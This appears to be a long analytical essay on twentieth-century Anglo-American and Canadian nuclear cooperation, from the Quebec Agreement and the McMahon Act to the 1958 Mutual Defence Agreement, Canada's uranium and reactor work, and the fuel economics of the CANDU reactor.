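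If ignorance in Congress was the cause, the remedy is to tell the leading power's legislature early, but the reaction in 1947 suggests that this would have had mixed results. Members of Congress were angry that Britain had a say over the American bomb and was receiving half of the Congo's uranium, and they showed little sign of wanting to honour a debt. Earlier disclosure might have won an exception for some scientific exchange, but Britain would probably have lost the consent clause even sooner. Ignorance in Congress also cannot explain the refusal by Truman, who had signed the November memorandum himself.

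Fear of spies explains the severity of the law better than it explains the original decision to stop sharing. Truman knew about the Canadian network when he promised cooperation in November 1945, and he gave other reasons in his April letter to Attlee, as he quotes it. The public scandal then made it very difficult for any politician to defend sharing with Britain. The fear was justified, because Klaus Fuchs, a member of the mission at Los Alamos, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, though the Americans did not learn this until 1950. Security checks that the leader trusts are the obvious remedy. They would have removed an argument against sharing but would not have given the Americans a reason to share.

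The last explanation concerns the legal form of the promises. *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (UK Parliament, 1943), the UK treaty record, lists a signature by each country and no ratification. Roosevelt had made an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the Senate. The agreement's standing was uncertain even in London. When MPs asked in 1954 whether the Cabinet had ever confirmed it, Churchill replied that the Cabinet records showed only that an official had cut out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink (Hansard, 1954).

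This suggests that a smaller partner should insist on a ratified treaty. Congress could still have broken the promise, because a later Act of Congress overrides a treaty within American law, but it would have had to do so knowingly. However, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected the Quebec Agreement as written. A treaty that could pass would have had to offer Britain less, though it might have lasted longer. It would probably have given Britain no say over the use of the bomb and replaced full cooperation with a specific trade of uranium for information.

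The legal form mattered most after August 1946. Until then, Truman could have resumed the exchange by changing his mind, so Britain needed to persuade only him. Once the McMahon Act was in force, Britain needed to persuade Congress as well.

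## The view that a country's own capability restores access: the British bomb and the 1958 agreement

Some British ministers believed that the United States would take Britain seriously again only if Britain had its own bomb. The best evidence for this view is the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, under which the United States has shared weapon designs with Britain on a scale it has offered no other country. But the agreement came almost six years after the first British test and nine months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, so British capability was not the only change that could explain it.

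### The decision to build a British bomb

On 10 August 1945, four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Attlee set up a small committee of ministers on atomic policy. It was officially named Gen 75, but he called it the "Atom Bomb Committee" and kept its business from the full Cabinet. In December it ordered a reactor to make plutonium. Officials thought that enough capacity for fifteen bombs a year would cost about £20 million, less than an equivalent enrichment plant. Truman had promised "full and effective" cooperation only a month earlier, so the McMahon Act cannot have been Britain's original reason for wanting plutonium.

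In October 1946 the committee was about to reject an enrichment plant costing at least another £30 million when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. Michael Perrin, an official who was present, later recalled Bevin saying that the American Secretary of State had just talked down to him and that he did not want any later foreign secretary to be treated the same way. In Perrin's account, Bevin said Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack" flying on top of it. The committee approved the plant. Brown dates the flag remark to a meeting in January 1947, but Perrin tied it to the argument over the plant.

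The physicist Patrick Blackett sent the committee a paper opposing a British bomb, but the Foreign Office dismissed the paper as "dangerous and misleading rubbish". The chiefs of staff wanted the weapon and estimated that Britain would need 200 by 1957. On 8 January 1947 six ministers decided to build it, in a separate committee that never met again. Brown notes that the main economic ministers were absent. Bevin argued that Britain must not accept an American monopoly.

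Bevin wanted American ministers to treat British ones as equals, which is a broader aim than obtaining American designs. His colleagues also feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union without a bomb. Access was one of several reasons for the programme, and ministers might well have gone ahead without any hope of it.

### The modus vivendi of 1948

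Britain's uranium stocks helped it get some American information before it had a bomb. By the end of 1947 a depot in Lancashire held 1,900 tons of Congolese ore that belonged to the joint Trust, and another 1,350 tons for British use. The American programme was very short of ore, so American officials wanted the stockpile.

The United States, Britain and Canada concluded a working arrangement, known as the modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948. It ended the Quebec Agreement and gave the United States more of the uranium. Britain gave up its remaining say over the use of the bomb and was to receive technical information in limited areas.

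The exchange soon ran into trouble, partly because Britain planned to build nuclear weapons. Brown writes that cooperation, especially on plutonium production, became controversial once Britain told the Combined Policy Committee of this plan. The American military also still doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. At this stage, the British programme made some American officials less willing to share, because it needed scarce ore, might fall into Soviet hands in a war, and had not yet produced anything the Americans wanted.

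### The 1949–1950 talks and the Fuchs case

In 1949 the United States offered to set aside American-made bombs for Britain if Britain cut back its own programme. Most of the bombs would have stayed in North America, but Britain would have had a claim on working weapons well before its own were ready in 1952. British officials refused to depend on others for "weapons of this supreme importance" because they thought such dependence incompatible with the status of a first-class power. They offered instead to limit their programme in return for American bombs. After the first Soviet test that August, they pressed for complete collaboration.

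Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the British proposal, as did leading senators. The talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, the spy in the Los Alamos mission, on 2 February 1950. Fuchs, by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, confessed to passing on information about both fission and hydrogen bombs. Acheson later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office. In 1951 Donald Maclean, the diplomat who had told the Combined Policy Committee about the British bomb and had been a Soviet spy throughout, fled to Moscow.

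The Fuchs case probably does not fully explain the failure. Brown judges that the chance of a joint programme was small even before the arrest, because the United States had already got what it wanted from the modus vivendi. But the case gave American opponents of sharing an argument that Britain could not answer for years.

### A British bomb without American designs

Britain exploded its first atomic device off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, with a yield of about 25 kilotons, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Less than a month later, the United States tested a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw little that the United States could gain from British knowledge.

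President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was more sympathetic. He thought the McMahon Act was a deplorable way to treat an ally and asked Congress to change it. A new law in 1954 and an agreement in June 1955 let the two countries share information for defence planning and training. But in July 1956, almost four years after the British test, the defence minister, Sir Walter Monckton, told MPs that the agreement still excluded information on how to design and make weapons (Hansard, 1956). That summer Eisenhower also had to withdraw an offer of submarine reactor technology after the Joint Committee objected.

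The British bomb did bring some benefits in 1956. The US Air Force decided to share part of its target planning with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were entering service with a few fission bombs. The US Air Force had a practical reason to coordinate, since both forces might attack the same places. Even so, the four years after the first British test are the best evidence against the claim that a bomb is enough to restore access.

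### The hydrogen bomb, Sputnik and the new law

Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Churchill argued that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power and to help prevent a major war. Brown adds that British leaders feared American recklessness as well as a Soviet attack, and hoped the new weapon would help them restrain the United States.

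Relations became much worse before they improved. In the autumn of 1956, Eisenhower refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis, and atomic talks stopped. Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, became prime minister in January 1957. The two met in Bermuda that March and discussed basing American Thor missiles in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union.

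The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Six days later Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, asking "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and suggesting that they pool their efforts. That same day, a fire broke out at the Windscale plutonium plant in northern England. Macmillan later had spare copies of the report on the fire destroyed because he was worried about what Congress would think of British competence. When he reached Washington late in October, he found the Americans badly shaken. The two leaders issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law.

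Britain's first hydrogen bomb tests, earlier in 1957, had fallen short of what the bomb's designers wanted. The designers succeeded on 8 November, with a 1.8-megaton explosion over Christmas Island in the Pacific. The House of Representatives passed the change to the law the following June. Eisenhower signed it on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

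### What the agreement allows

The agreement has two main parts, one on information and one on materials and equipment. The original text covered weapon designs, military plans and submarine propulsion. A 1959 amendment added non-nuclear parts of weapons and, as a minister explained in Hansard (1990), nuclear materials for military purposes. The governments signed the latest amendment on 25 July 2024, and it took effect that November.

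| | 1958 text with the 1959 amendment | Since the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon information | The owner shares what it decides the other country needs to improve its weapons | The same rule, with updated categories |
| Naval reactors | Britain may buy one American submarine reactor and ten years' fuel | Either country may sell the other reactors, parts and fuel for naval vessels |
| Non-nuclear weapon parts | The United States may supply them to Britain | The same, with no expiry date |
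| Plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium (a form of hydrogen used in weapons) | Either country may supply the other for military use | The same, with no expiry date |
| Complete nuclear weapons | No transfers | No transfers |

At the first meetings, in August 1958, American scientists described nine of their weapon designs and British scientists described seven of theirs. After a second meeting in September, John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that the British had gained two years of knowledge. A bomb with an adapted American warhead cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the British design it replaced. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States more than five tonnes of plutonium in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium.

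Before 2024 the two governments had to renew the provisions on materials and equipment every five or ten years. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the whole agreement as now "enduring", but the text compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* still allows either country to end the article on information with a year's notice. Each country also decides for itself whether sharing would be an unreasonable risk to its own security, and quantities and terms for materials remain open to negotiation. The American commitment is much firmer than Roosevelt's promises because it rests on a law that Congress passed with full knowledge, but it does not oblige the United States to hand over any particular design.

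### How much the British bomb explains

By 1958 British capability had grown, but American fear of the Soviet Union had grown too. The two governments had also repaired relations after Suez, and the United States wanted British bases for its missiles. All four changes came within about two years, so their order and the wording of the law are the best evidence of what each contributed.

The order of events suggests that Sputnik prompted the United States to act when it did. Eisenhower had disliked the McMahon Act since at least 1953, but Congress would not let him change it much. He promised a new law three weeks after Sputnik and two weeks before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that Britain bluffed about its hydrogen bomb and that the bluff helped to produce the close partnership. This could explain how the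 bomb influenced the United States before the successful test, but only if American officials believed the bluff. They had experience of analysing fallout from other countries' tests, so they may have seen through it.

The Americans also do not seem to have expected to learn much. Macmillan wrote in his diary after the first meetings that they had thought the exchange would be "all give" and were surprised to find the British ahead in some respects. The Atomic Energy Commission then told Congress that certain British advances would benefit the United States. This is good evidence that British science was valuable, but the Americans discovered it too late for it to explain their decision, though it may help explain why the exchange continued.

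British capability plays a larger part in the text of the law. Eisenhower's officials had asked for wide discretion to cooperate with NATO allies, but Congress narrowed it. Under a provision still in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a country may receive non-nuclear weapon parts, or nuclear material for weapons, only if it has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The law put the same condition on information about weapon design, and in 1958 only Britain met it. No such condition applies to the sale of military reactors. Congress was willing to help other allies in various ways but did not want to help any of them become a new nuclear power, an objection that did not apply to Britain because it already was one.

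It is less clear that the hydrogen bomb itself was necessary. Britain had been making fission weapons for several years, and the provision does not mention hydrogen bombs. But the November test weakened the old argument about spies. Members of Congress could see less point in keeping secrets from a country that had worked out the main ones for itself, especially when the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead.

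The law also requires "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, which Britain could provide through its bases and forces. Bases alone cannot explain Britain's access to weapon designs, because hosting American bombers since 1948 had not secured it. The bases mattered more after Sputnik, when the United States had no long-range missiles in service and needed somewhere to put shorter-range ones. The repair of relations after Suez was probably a precondition, because talks about missiles and target planning had begun before the crisis and resumed after it.

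This evidence supports a modest version of the British argument. Sputnik explains why the United States changed its policy, and the British bomb explains why Britain benefited so much more than other allies. Without the bomb, Britain would probably have received only the reactors and defence plans available to other allies, and it might have waited several more years for anything beyond those if Sputnik had not happened.

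### Skybolt, Nassau and the price of access

Access to American technology made it harder to justify paying for British alternatives. In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, and arranged to buy Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile that the United States was developing. Macmillan also let American submarines use a base in Scotland. Late in 1962 President Kennedy's administration cancelled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed several tests. Britain, unlike the United States, had no other missile to replace it.

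Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and promised to assign them to NATO except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Some of Kennedy's advisers preferred to let the British force lapse, so this is a fairly convincing case of a smaller power changing the leader's course. But Macmillan used his influence to secure another American missile, and Britain later replaced Polaris with Trident, which is also American.

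Britain depended on the United States for more than missiles. It stopped enriching uranium for military use in 1963 and relied on American plants. It had begun testing its weapons underground in Nevada in 1962, and its tests stopped when President George H. W. Bush halted testing there in 1992. The agreement also forbids Britain to pass American information to another country without permission, which limits whom else it can work with. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* describes the level of dependency as unique among nuclear-weapon states.

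British officials reply that only the prime minister can order the weapons' use. In evidence published in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), the defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid said that the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money, though he could not put a figure on it. He accepted that Britain gained more than the United States did. He also said the partnership was "premised upon" Britain's status as an independent nuclear power, and pointed to the expertise at Aldermaston, the main weapons site, where about 7,000 people work. If he is right, Britain has to keep paying for scientists whom the Americans find useful, because the capability it built in the 1950s is not enough to sustain the partnership.

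Churchill had wanted the hydrogen bomb partly to restrain the United States, but it did little to achieve this. Britain had given up its say over American weapons in 1948, and the 1958 agreement did not restore it. The London Review of Books essay concludes that the United States instead gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. That may understate the freedom Britain kept over its own weapons, but Britain gained much more in access than in influence over American decisions.

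### France

A bomb does not guarantee this kind of access. France tested a fission bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but the United States never offered it an agreement as broad as Britain's. In 1959, President Charles de Gaulle had refused to accept American nuclear weapons on French soil unless France controlled them. After Nassau, Kennedy offered him Polaris on similar terms to Britain's. De Gaulle turned the offer down, partly because France did not yet have suitable submarines or warheads and partly because he did not want to depend on the United States. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's military command.

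American officials secretly gave French weapon designers some help from the 1970s, so capability eventually brought France a little access as well. That access never approached the British level, and Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that he knew only of some high-level dialogue between France and the United States. Britain probably got more because it offered bases and fitted its forces into American plans in return, while France refused to do either on American terms. France had to develop its own missiles at great expense, but no American president could cancel them.

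## The view that scarce materials and skills earn a place: Canada in the wartime project

From 1943 a Canadian minister sat on the committee that oversaw the atomic partnership, although Canada never built a bomb. On one view, a state earns such a place by supplying what the leading power cannot easily replace, and it keeps some of the gains after that power's project ends. Canada supplied uranium ore, the only uranium refinery then working in North America, heavy water and a site for a reactor laboratory. The Americans found other sources for most of these before the war ended, so the Canadian case also shows that such scarcity can end quickly.

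### Ore, refining and heavy water

In May 1930 the prospector Gilbert LaBine found pitchblende, a mineral rich in uranium, beside Great Bear Lake, near the Arctic Circle. His company, Eldorado Gold Mines, mined it for radium, which hospitals used to treat cancer. Uranium was a by-product with few buyers. Eldorado opened a refinery at Port Hope, on Lake Ontario, in 1933, and closed the mine in 1940 because it had enough ore in stock for five years.

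The Americans bought eight tons of uranium oxide in 1941 for experiments and ordered another 60 in March 1942, enough to reopen the mine. According to the official histories excerpted in *Use of Canadian Uranium* (Edwards, 1998), water kept flooding the workings, and monthly output fell from 80,000 pounds of oxide in August 1943 to about 18,000 that December.

By then the mine mattered less. In the summer of 1942 Eldorado's American sales agent tried to buy very rich ore from the Belgian Congo that had been stored on Staten Island, New York, since 1940. The US Army learned of the ore from his application for an export licence and bought all 1,250 tons in September. The US National Park Service says the Belgian company Union Minière supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium, and that the Americans might not have been able to make the 1945 bombs without it.

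| Source | Uranium oxide bought, captured or under contract by the end of 1946 (short tons) | Share | Oxide in the ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,983 | 68% | 65% |
| United States | 1,349 | 13% | 0.25% |
| Canada | 1,137 | 11% | 1% |
| Captured in Europe or bought from dealers | 751 | 7% | Various |

The Congolese ore still needed refining, and in 1942 only Port Hope could do it quickly. Robert Bothwell, who wrote Eldorado's official history, argues that from then on the refinery was Canada's main contribution. By the end of 1946, Port Hope had produced more than twice as much oxide from Congolese ore as from Canadian ore. But its special position was brief, because Linde Air Products finished a refinery for the project at Tonawanda, New York, in July 1943. By December, the new plant was running above its planned capacity.

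Something similar happened with heavy water. In August 1942 the mining company Cominco agreed to make it for the Americans at its smelter in Trail, British Columbia. The chemical company DuPont then built three heavy-water plants in the United States, which began operating in 1943.

C. J. Mackenzie, president of Canada's National Research Council, said after the war that the Americans might have built a bomb without any Canadian material. He was probably right about the war as a whole, but Canadian uranium mattered most in 1942, when the Americans needed it for their first experimental reactors and had not yet bought the Congolese ore.

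### The purchase of Eldorado

On 15 June 1942 G. P. Thomson, who had chaired the MAUD Committee, and the British official Michael Perrin told Mackenzie King about the bomb. Perrin remembered "a look of absolute horror and panic" on the prime minister's face. The British feared that somebody would corner the uranium market, so they wanted a government to take control of Eldorado. A month later a secret order set aside $4.9 million for Canada to buy enough shares to take control, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *At the Port Radium dock, sacks of uranium concentrate await shipment*. LaBine sold his quarter of the company, then spent about eighteen months quietly buying out other shareholders with the help of a banker. In January 1944 C. D. Howe, the munitions minister, announced that the state now owned Eldorado.

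The Americans were quicker, signing contracts with Eldorado for 350 tons of oxide in July 1942 and another 500 in December. With an earlier order for 60 tons, that made 910 tons, about four-fifths of the Canadian oxide the project had under contract by the end of 1946. Britain had already let the Americans take 20 tons of its allocation and now had no uranium for a reactor. Wilfrid Eggleston, the official historian of Canada's atomic energy company, writes that for a time the Canadian government could not even find out what Eldorado had agreed to. Mackenzie complained to General Groves in July 1943. Groves replied that his programme was too short of uranium to spare what Canada wanted, but that he was willing to look for ways to increase supply.

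The Canadian government was in a weaker position than Eggleston thought. He believed it "held all the cards" because it could have taken over Eldorado and its contracts at any time. But once the US Army had the Congolese ore, Canada could not stop the project by withholding its own. Closing the refinery could have done more damage, at least until the Tonawanda plant opened. That would have meant obstructing an ally's weapon during a war, however, and there is little sign that Canadian ministers considered it.

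### The Montreal Laboratory

Canada acquired its reactor scientists because Britain and the United States disagreed over where they should work. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, two physicists who had worked in Paris, escaped to England in June 1940 with 185 kilograms of heavy water, almost the entire world supply. At Cambridge they showed that a chain reaction in natural uranium and heavy water was feasible, but they had far too little of either material for a reactor. The British wanted to move the group closer to American supplies. American officials objected because only one of its six senior scientists was British and because the French had filed patents on reactors. Thomson suggested Canada as a compromise.

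Mackenzie saw a chance to get in "on the ground floor of a great technological process" (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research*, 2021). Canada had made a small start in 1940, when the physicist George Laurence began stacking half a ton of uranium oxide with ten tons of coke in an Ottawa basement to see whether a reactor was possible, but impurities absorbed too many of the neutrons. Howe approved the joint laboratory on 17 August 1942 with the words "Okay, let's go", according to *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012), by Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC. The two governments agreed to divide the costs, but the British share came out of a billion-dollar wartime gift from Canada, so Canada in effect paid both shares. The laboratory was planned for about 30 scientists but eventually had more than 300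 staff, about half of them Canadians whom Laurence had recruited.

The first staff reached Montreal late in 1942, just as the Americans were cutting off the exchange of information. On 2 January 1943 James Conant wrote to Mackenzie that neither Canada nor Britain could produce plutonium or uranium-235 in time for the war, so the United States would share less. Andrews and colleagues add that Enrico Fermi's graphite reactor had started up in Chicago a month earlier, which made heavy-water research less important to the Americans. The laboratory could not get heavy water from Trail or uranium from Eldorado, because the Americans had both under contract. It had only what Halban had brought from France. By June 1943 its work had almost stopped, and the Canadian government proposed closing it.

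This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view. In the first half of 1943 Port Hope was refining ore that the Americans urgently needed, yet they let the Canadian laboratory run out of materials. Eldorado had promised them the uranium for money alone, so they did not have to give Canada information to get it.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist in Montreal, had worked on plutonium in Chicago and had never handed in his badge. When he went back to visit, his friends let him "borrow" four micrograms of plutonium, along with some fission products from which he extracted another three. With these he could begin studying how to separate plutonium from used fuel.

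### Chalk River, ZEEP and NRX

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 reopened the exchange in principle, but Groves, Mackenzie and James Chadwick took until the following spring to settle what it meant for Montreal. On 13 April 1944 the Combined Policy Committee approved a large heavy-water reactor in Canada. Groves insisted on a British director, and John Cockcroft replaced Halban, a poor administrator whom the Americans considered a security risk.

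Groves and Chadwick knew that the reactor would come too late to help in the war. According to Andrews and colleagues, they supported it because the design had technical advantages and might be useful afterwards. The United States was therefore helping a partner without an immediate need for the work, which the bleakest view of partnership does not predict. However, the Americans gave up little by helping, since they had their own heavy-water reactor running by May 1944. Groves lent the laboratory 19 tons of heavy water and five tons of uranium metal, and sold Canada another ten tons of uranium rods. He continued to withhold the chemistry of plutonium, but supplied used uranium from which the scientists could work it out themselves.

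The Canadians chose a site at Chalk River, about 180 kilometres up the Ottawa River from the capital. Kowarski, who had stayed in Cambridge because he would not work under Halban, came over to lead the design of a small test reactor called ZEEP (Zero Energy Experimental Pile). On 5 September 1945 it became the first reactor to run outside the United States. It could produce only about 3.5 watts continuously, because it was built to find the best arrangement of uranium and heavy water for a larger reactor, NRX. NRX started in July 1947 with a design output of ten megawatts, and for a time it was the most powerful research reactor in the world. In August 1949 Chalk River began extracting plutonium with a process its own chemists had developed.

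Britain had largely withdrawn by then. In November 1945, without consulting Canada, it announced that Cockcroft would head its new research centre at Harwell. Three months later it told the Combined Policy Committee that it would build a reactor at home. Howe, who had understood that Chalk River would be a joint enterprise, was furious. He instructed the Canadian ambassador in Washington, Lester Pearson, to tell the committee that nuclear cooperation with Britain was over. The Americans had been willing to accept a plutonium plant in Canada, but the British did not want to depend on Canada for plutonium. This quarrel may help explain why Canada gave Attlee so little support against Truman that spring.

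### What the seat was worth

Mackenzie King hosted the Quebec conference but did not take part in its atomic negotiations. Andrews and colleagues describe Canada as one of three parties to the agreement, but only Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. Canada therefore had no right to be consulted before either of them used the bomb. Churchill got King's approval to put Howe on the Combined Policy Committee and then suggested the appointment to Roosevelt, so Canada owed its seat partly to British sponsorship.

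Howe knew before Hiroshima that the Allies meant to use the bomb against Japan, but there is no sign that he influenced the decision. Canada's most valuable gain through the committee was the NRX reactor, but Howe's part in obtaining it is uncertain because Chadwick and Mackenzie had already agreed the main terms with Groves.

Canada also had a trustee, George Bateman, on the Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium abroad for the partners. In 1944 the Trust bought 1,720 tons of oxide from the Congo, using a special account exempt from the usual audits. In 1946 Groves and Chadwick agreed that the United States would keep everything delivered up to March and split later supplies equally with Britain. Canada had its own ore and was not part of the division.

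Canada's formal status improved when King signed the November 1945 memorandum alongside Truman and Attlee. A month earlier he had written in his diary how strange it was to be "at the very centre of the problem", and the first reason he gave was that Canada possessed uranium. The McMahon Act still shut out both Canada and Britain, but Canada suffered less because it already had most of what it needed to finish NRX and was not trying to make a weapon.

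### Why Canada did not build a bomb

In December 1945 Howe told the House of Commons that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs. Canadian ministers do not seem to have argued about it as Attlee's ministers did, so any account of their reasons is partly inference.

Security was probably the most important factor. Canada had less reason than Britain to fear that the Americans would abandon it, because they could hardly defend their own territory while leaving Canada exposed. Canada also had no great-power status to protect, whereas Britain's had mattered a great deal to Bevin.

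Cost would have been another obstacle. The Montreal project had cost about $22 million by the end of 1946, and Eggleston calls the programme it began the greatest scientific project in Canada's history. A weapons programme would have cost much more. NRX's designers expected it to make seven grams of plutonium a day, and the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about six kilograms. At that rate, the reactor would have had to run without a break for more than two years to make enough for one bomb.

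Canada was still willing to help other countries make nuclear weapons. It exported uranium for weapons until 1965. Between 1959 and 1964 it also sent the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says went into stocks for the American weapons programme. From the end of 1963 until 1984, Canadian forces were equipped to use American nuclear warheads, which stayed in American custody.

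### Belgium and the richest ore

Uranium ore alone does not explain Canada's seat. Belgium's colony in the Congo supplied six times as much uranium as Canada did, from ore 65 times as rich, but Belgium had no place on either the Combined Policy Committee or the Combined Development Trust.

Part of the reason is that a private company made the first bargain. Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, had shipped the ore to New York because he feared Germany would take over the Congo. In September 1942 he and Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the US Army made an eight-sentence agreement, which Nichols wrote on a yellow legal pad. The Americans got the ore on Staten Island and first claim on another 3,000 tons in Africa. They paid $1.60 a pound, of which a dollar went to Union Minière's subsidiary and 60 cents to Eldorado for refining.

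The Belgian government, in exile in London, had more bargaining power once the Americans wanted the flooded Congo mine reopened. Under an agreement of September 1944, Belgium promised its uranium to Britain and the United States for ten years. Income from the sales helped pay for Belgian nuclear research. The two buyers also promised to let Belgium share, on equitable terms, in any commercial energy they produced from its ore. Two years later the McMahon Act ruled out exchanges of information on industrial uses, which made that promise very hard to keep. Belgium gained money and a start in civil nuclear power but had no part in running the project.

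Canada probably did better because it had a refinery and a laboratory as well as ore, its territory was safe from invasion, and Britain wanted it on the committee. People at the mines had no part in any of these bargains. At Great Bear Lake, they included the Dene, an Indigenous people whom Eldorado employed to carry ore. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* reports that some Dene believe uranium from there went into the Hiroshima bomb, a claim Bothwell disputes.

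### The uranium market after the war

The Trust's founders had hoped to control most of the world's uranium, but it turned out to be fairly common. The Trust's successor encouraged prospecting in Canada, South Africa and Australia. In the mid-1950s prospectors rushed to the area around Elliot Lake, Ontario, where mining companies opened about a dozen mines. By 1958 uranium was Canada's most valuable mineral export, worth $274 million that year.

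American mining was growing quickly too. A US Department of Energy history excerpted by Edwards estimates that domestic mines eventually supplied about half of the uranium in the American weapons complex. In 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided not to use its options to buy more Canadian uranium after existing contracts ended in the early 1960s. Canadian mines closed, and companies abandoned some sites. Canada had earned a great deal from its ore, but it could not make the Americans keep buying once they had enough of their own.

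### Ore compared with trained people

Uranium ore helped bring the scientists to Canada. Andrews and colleagues list nearness to Canadian uranium among Britain's reasons for moving its project to North America, along with distance from the war and the chance to work with the Americans. Howe might not have had a seat without the ore. But it gave Canada bargaining power only briefly, because the US Army bought the Congolese stockpile three months after King first heard about the bomb.

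The trained people had a longer effect. Their work at Chalk River led to Canada's later power reactors, and it continued after Britain recalled Cockcroft. His successor, W. B. Lewis, held senior posts there until 1973. American secrecy about plutonium chemistry delayed the laboratory's work but did not stop it. The knowledge also spread to other countries. Groves wanted the French scientists out of the project, and all of them had left by January 1946. Kowarski then led the building of France's first reactor, a heavy-water reactor that started up in 1948.

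The Montreal scientists had the skills but could do little in 1943 without uranium and heavy water, and they built their first reactors largely with what Groves lent or sold them. In the end, Canada gained mostly autonomy. After 1947 it could run its own reactor whatever Congress decided, but it had no more control over the American arsenal than Belgium did.

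## The view that an independent technology is the better aim: Canada's CANDU reactor

In the 1950s, when the United States controlled nearly all the enriched fuel on sale outside the Soviet bloc, Canada began to design power reactors that ran on natural uranium. On one view, this was the right choice, because a secondary power should look for a design it can build, fuel and repair without the leader's permission. *Letter from the Editor*, in the pro-nuclear newsletter Atomic Insights, argues that Canada deliberately chose a fuel American politicians could not withhold, because the US government attached conditions to its enriched uranium and had already proved an unreliable partner.

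### How a CANDU reactor works

CANDU stands for Canada Deuterium Uranium. The core is a large tank of cool heavy water at low pressure, with several hundred horizontal tubes running through it. The version that Canada exported most has 380 tubes, each holding 12 bundles of uranium oxide fuel. Each bundle is half a metre long and weighs about 20 kilograms. The heavy water between the tubes is the moderator. Inside the tubes, a separate flow of heavy water under high pressure carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

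Most other power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enclose the whole core in one thick steel pressure vessel. Canadian factories could not make vessels of that size. Even the fairly small one first planned for the prototype had to come from Scotland, so the designers switched to pressure tubes, which are only about ten centimetres wide. Physics Today's *Canada's nuclear future brightens* attributes much of CANDU's design to this weakness in manufacturing, but the weakness explains the tubes better than the fuel. Canada used natural uranium because it had no enrichment plant, and heavy water because its scientists at Chalk River had worked almost entirely with it since the war. A wish for independence probably strengthened a choice that already suited Canadian industry.

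Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that operators have to replace the fuel continually. Two machines clamp on to opposite ends of a tube of fuel, and one pushes in fresh bundles while the other catches the used ones. The reactor keeps running at power during this process, whereas a light-water reactor has to shut down for refuelling, usually every year or two.

### The enrichment that CANDU avoids

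Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 4% enriched fuel. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and the plant discards depleted uranium, called tails, that still contains 0.25%. All the uranium-235 that enters must leave in either the fuel or the tails, so the plant needs (4 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 8.13 kilograms of natural uranium. The other 7.13 kilograms become tails.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on x, the fraction of uranium-235 in it:

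V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters:

(1 × 2.92) + (7.13 × 5.96) − (8.13 × 4.87) ≈ 5.8 SWU

The same method gives 7.9 SWU for a kilogram of 5% fuel, which matches the example in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. An SWU measures separation rather than energy, and the electricity used per SWU depends on the machine. The porous-barrier plants that the United States ran in the 1950s and 1960s used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, enriching the kilogram of 4% fuel took about 14,600 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 4% of the electricity the fuel would later generate.

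CANDU needs none of this work, but it gets much less heat from each kilogram of fuel. This quantity, called the burn-up, is typically 7.5 megawatt-days for CANDU fuel and 45 for 4% fuel. A light-water plant also turns slightly more of its heat into electricity (about 33%, against 30%). The table uses these figures to compare the two reactor types for the same output.

| To generate about 356 megawatt-hours | Light-water reactor | CANDU |
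|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 8.1 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Enrichment | 5.8 SWU | None |
| Spent fuel | 1 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Depleted uranium left over | 7.1 kg | None |

On these assumptions, CANDU uses nearly a fifth less mined uranium. *CANDU Reactors*, an industry guide, puts the saving at about 15%, and other estimates reach 40%. The extra spent fuel is a drawback because it all needs storage, although each kilogram is less radioactive.

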